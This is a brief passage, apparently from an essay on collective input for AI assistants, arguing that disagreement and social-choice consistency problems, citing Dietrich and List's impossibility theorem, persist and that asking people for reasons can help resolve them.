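People would still be in conflict even with better input. Negotiators can fail to agree on what an assistant's role requires, and two people's priorities can clash as badly as their preferences do. Written standards also raise the consistency problems that Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem describes. Asking for reasons helps because people can respond to them, and sometimes change their minds before a vote.
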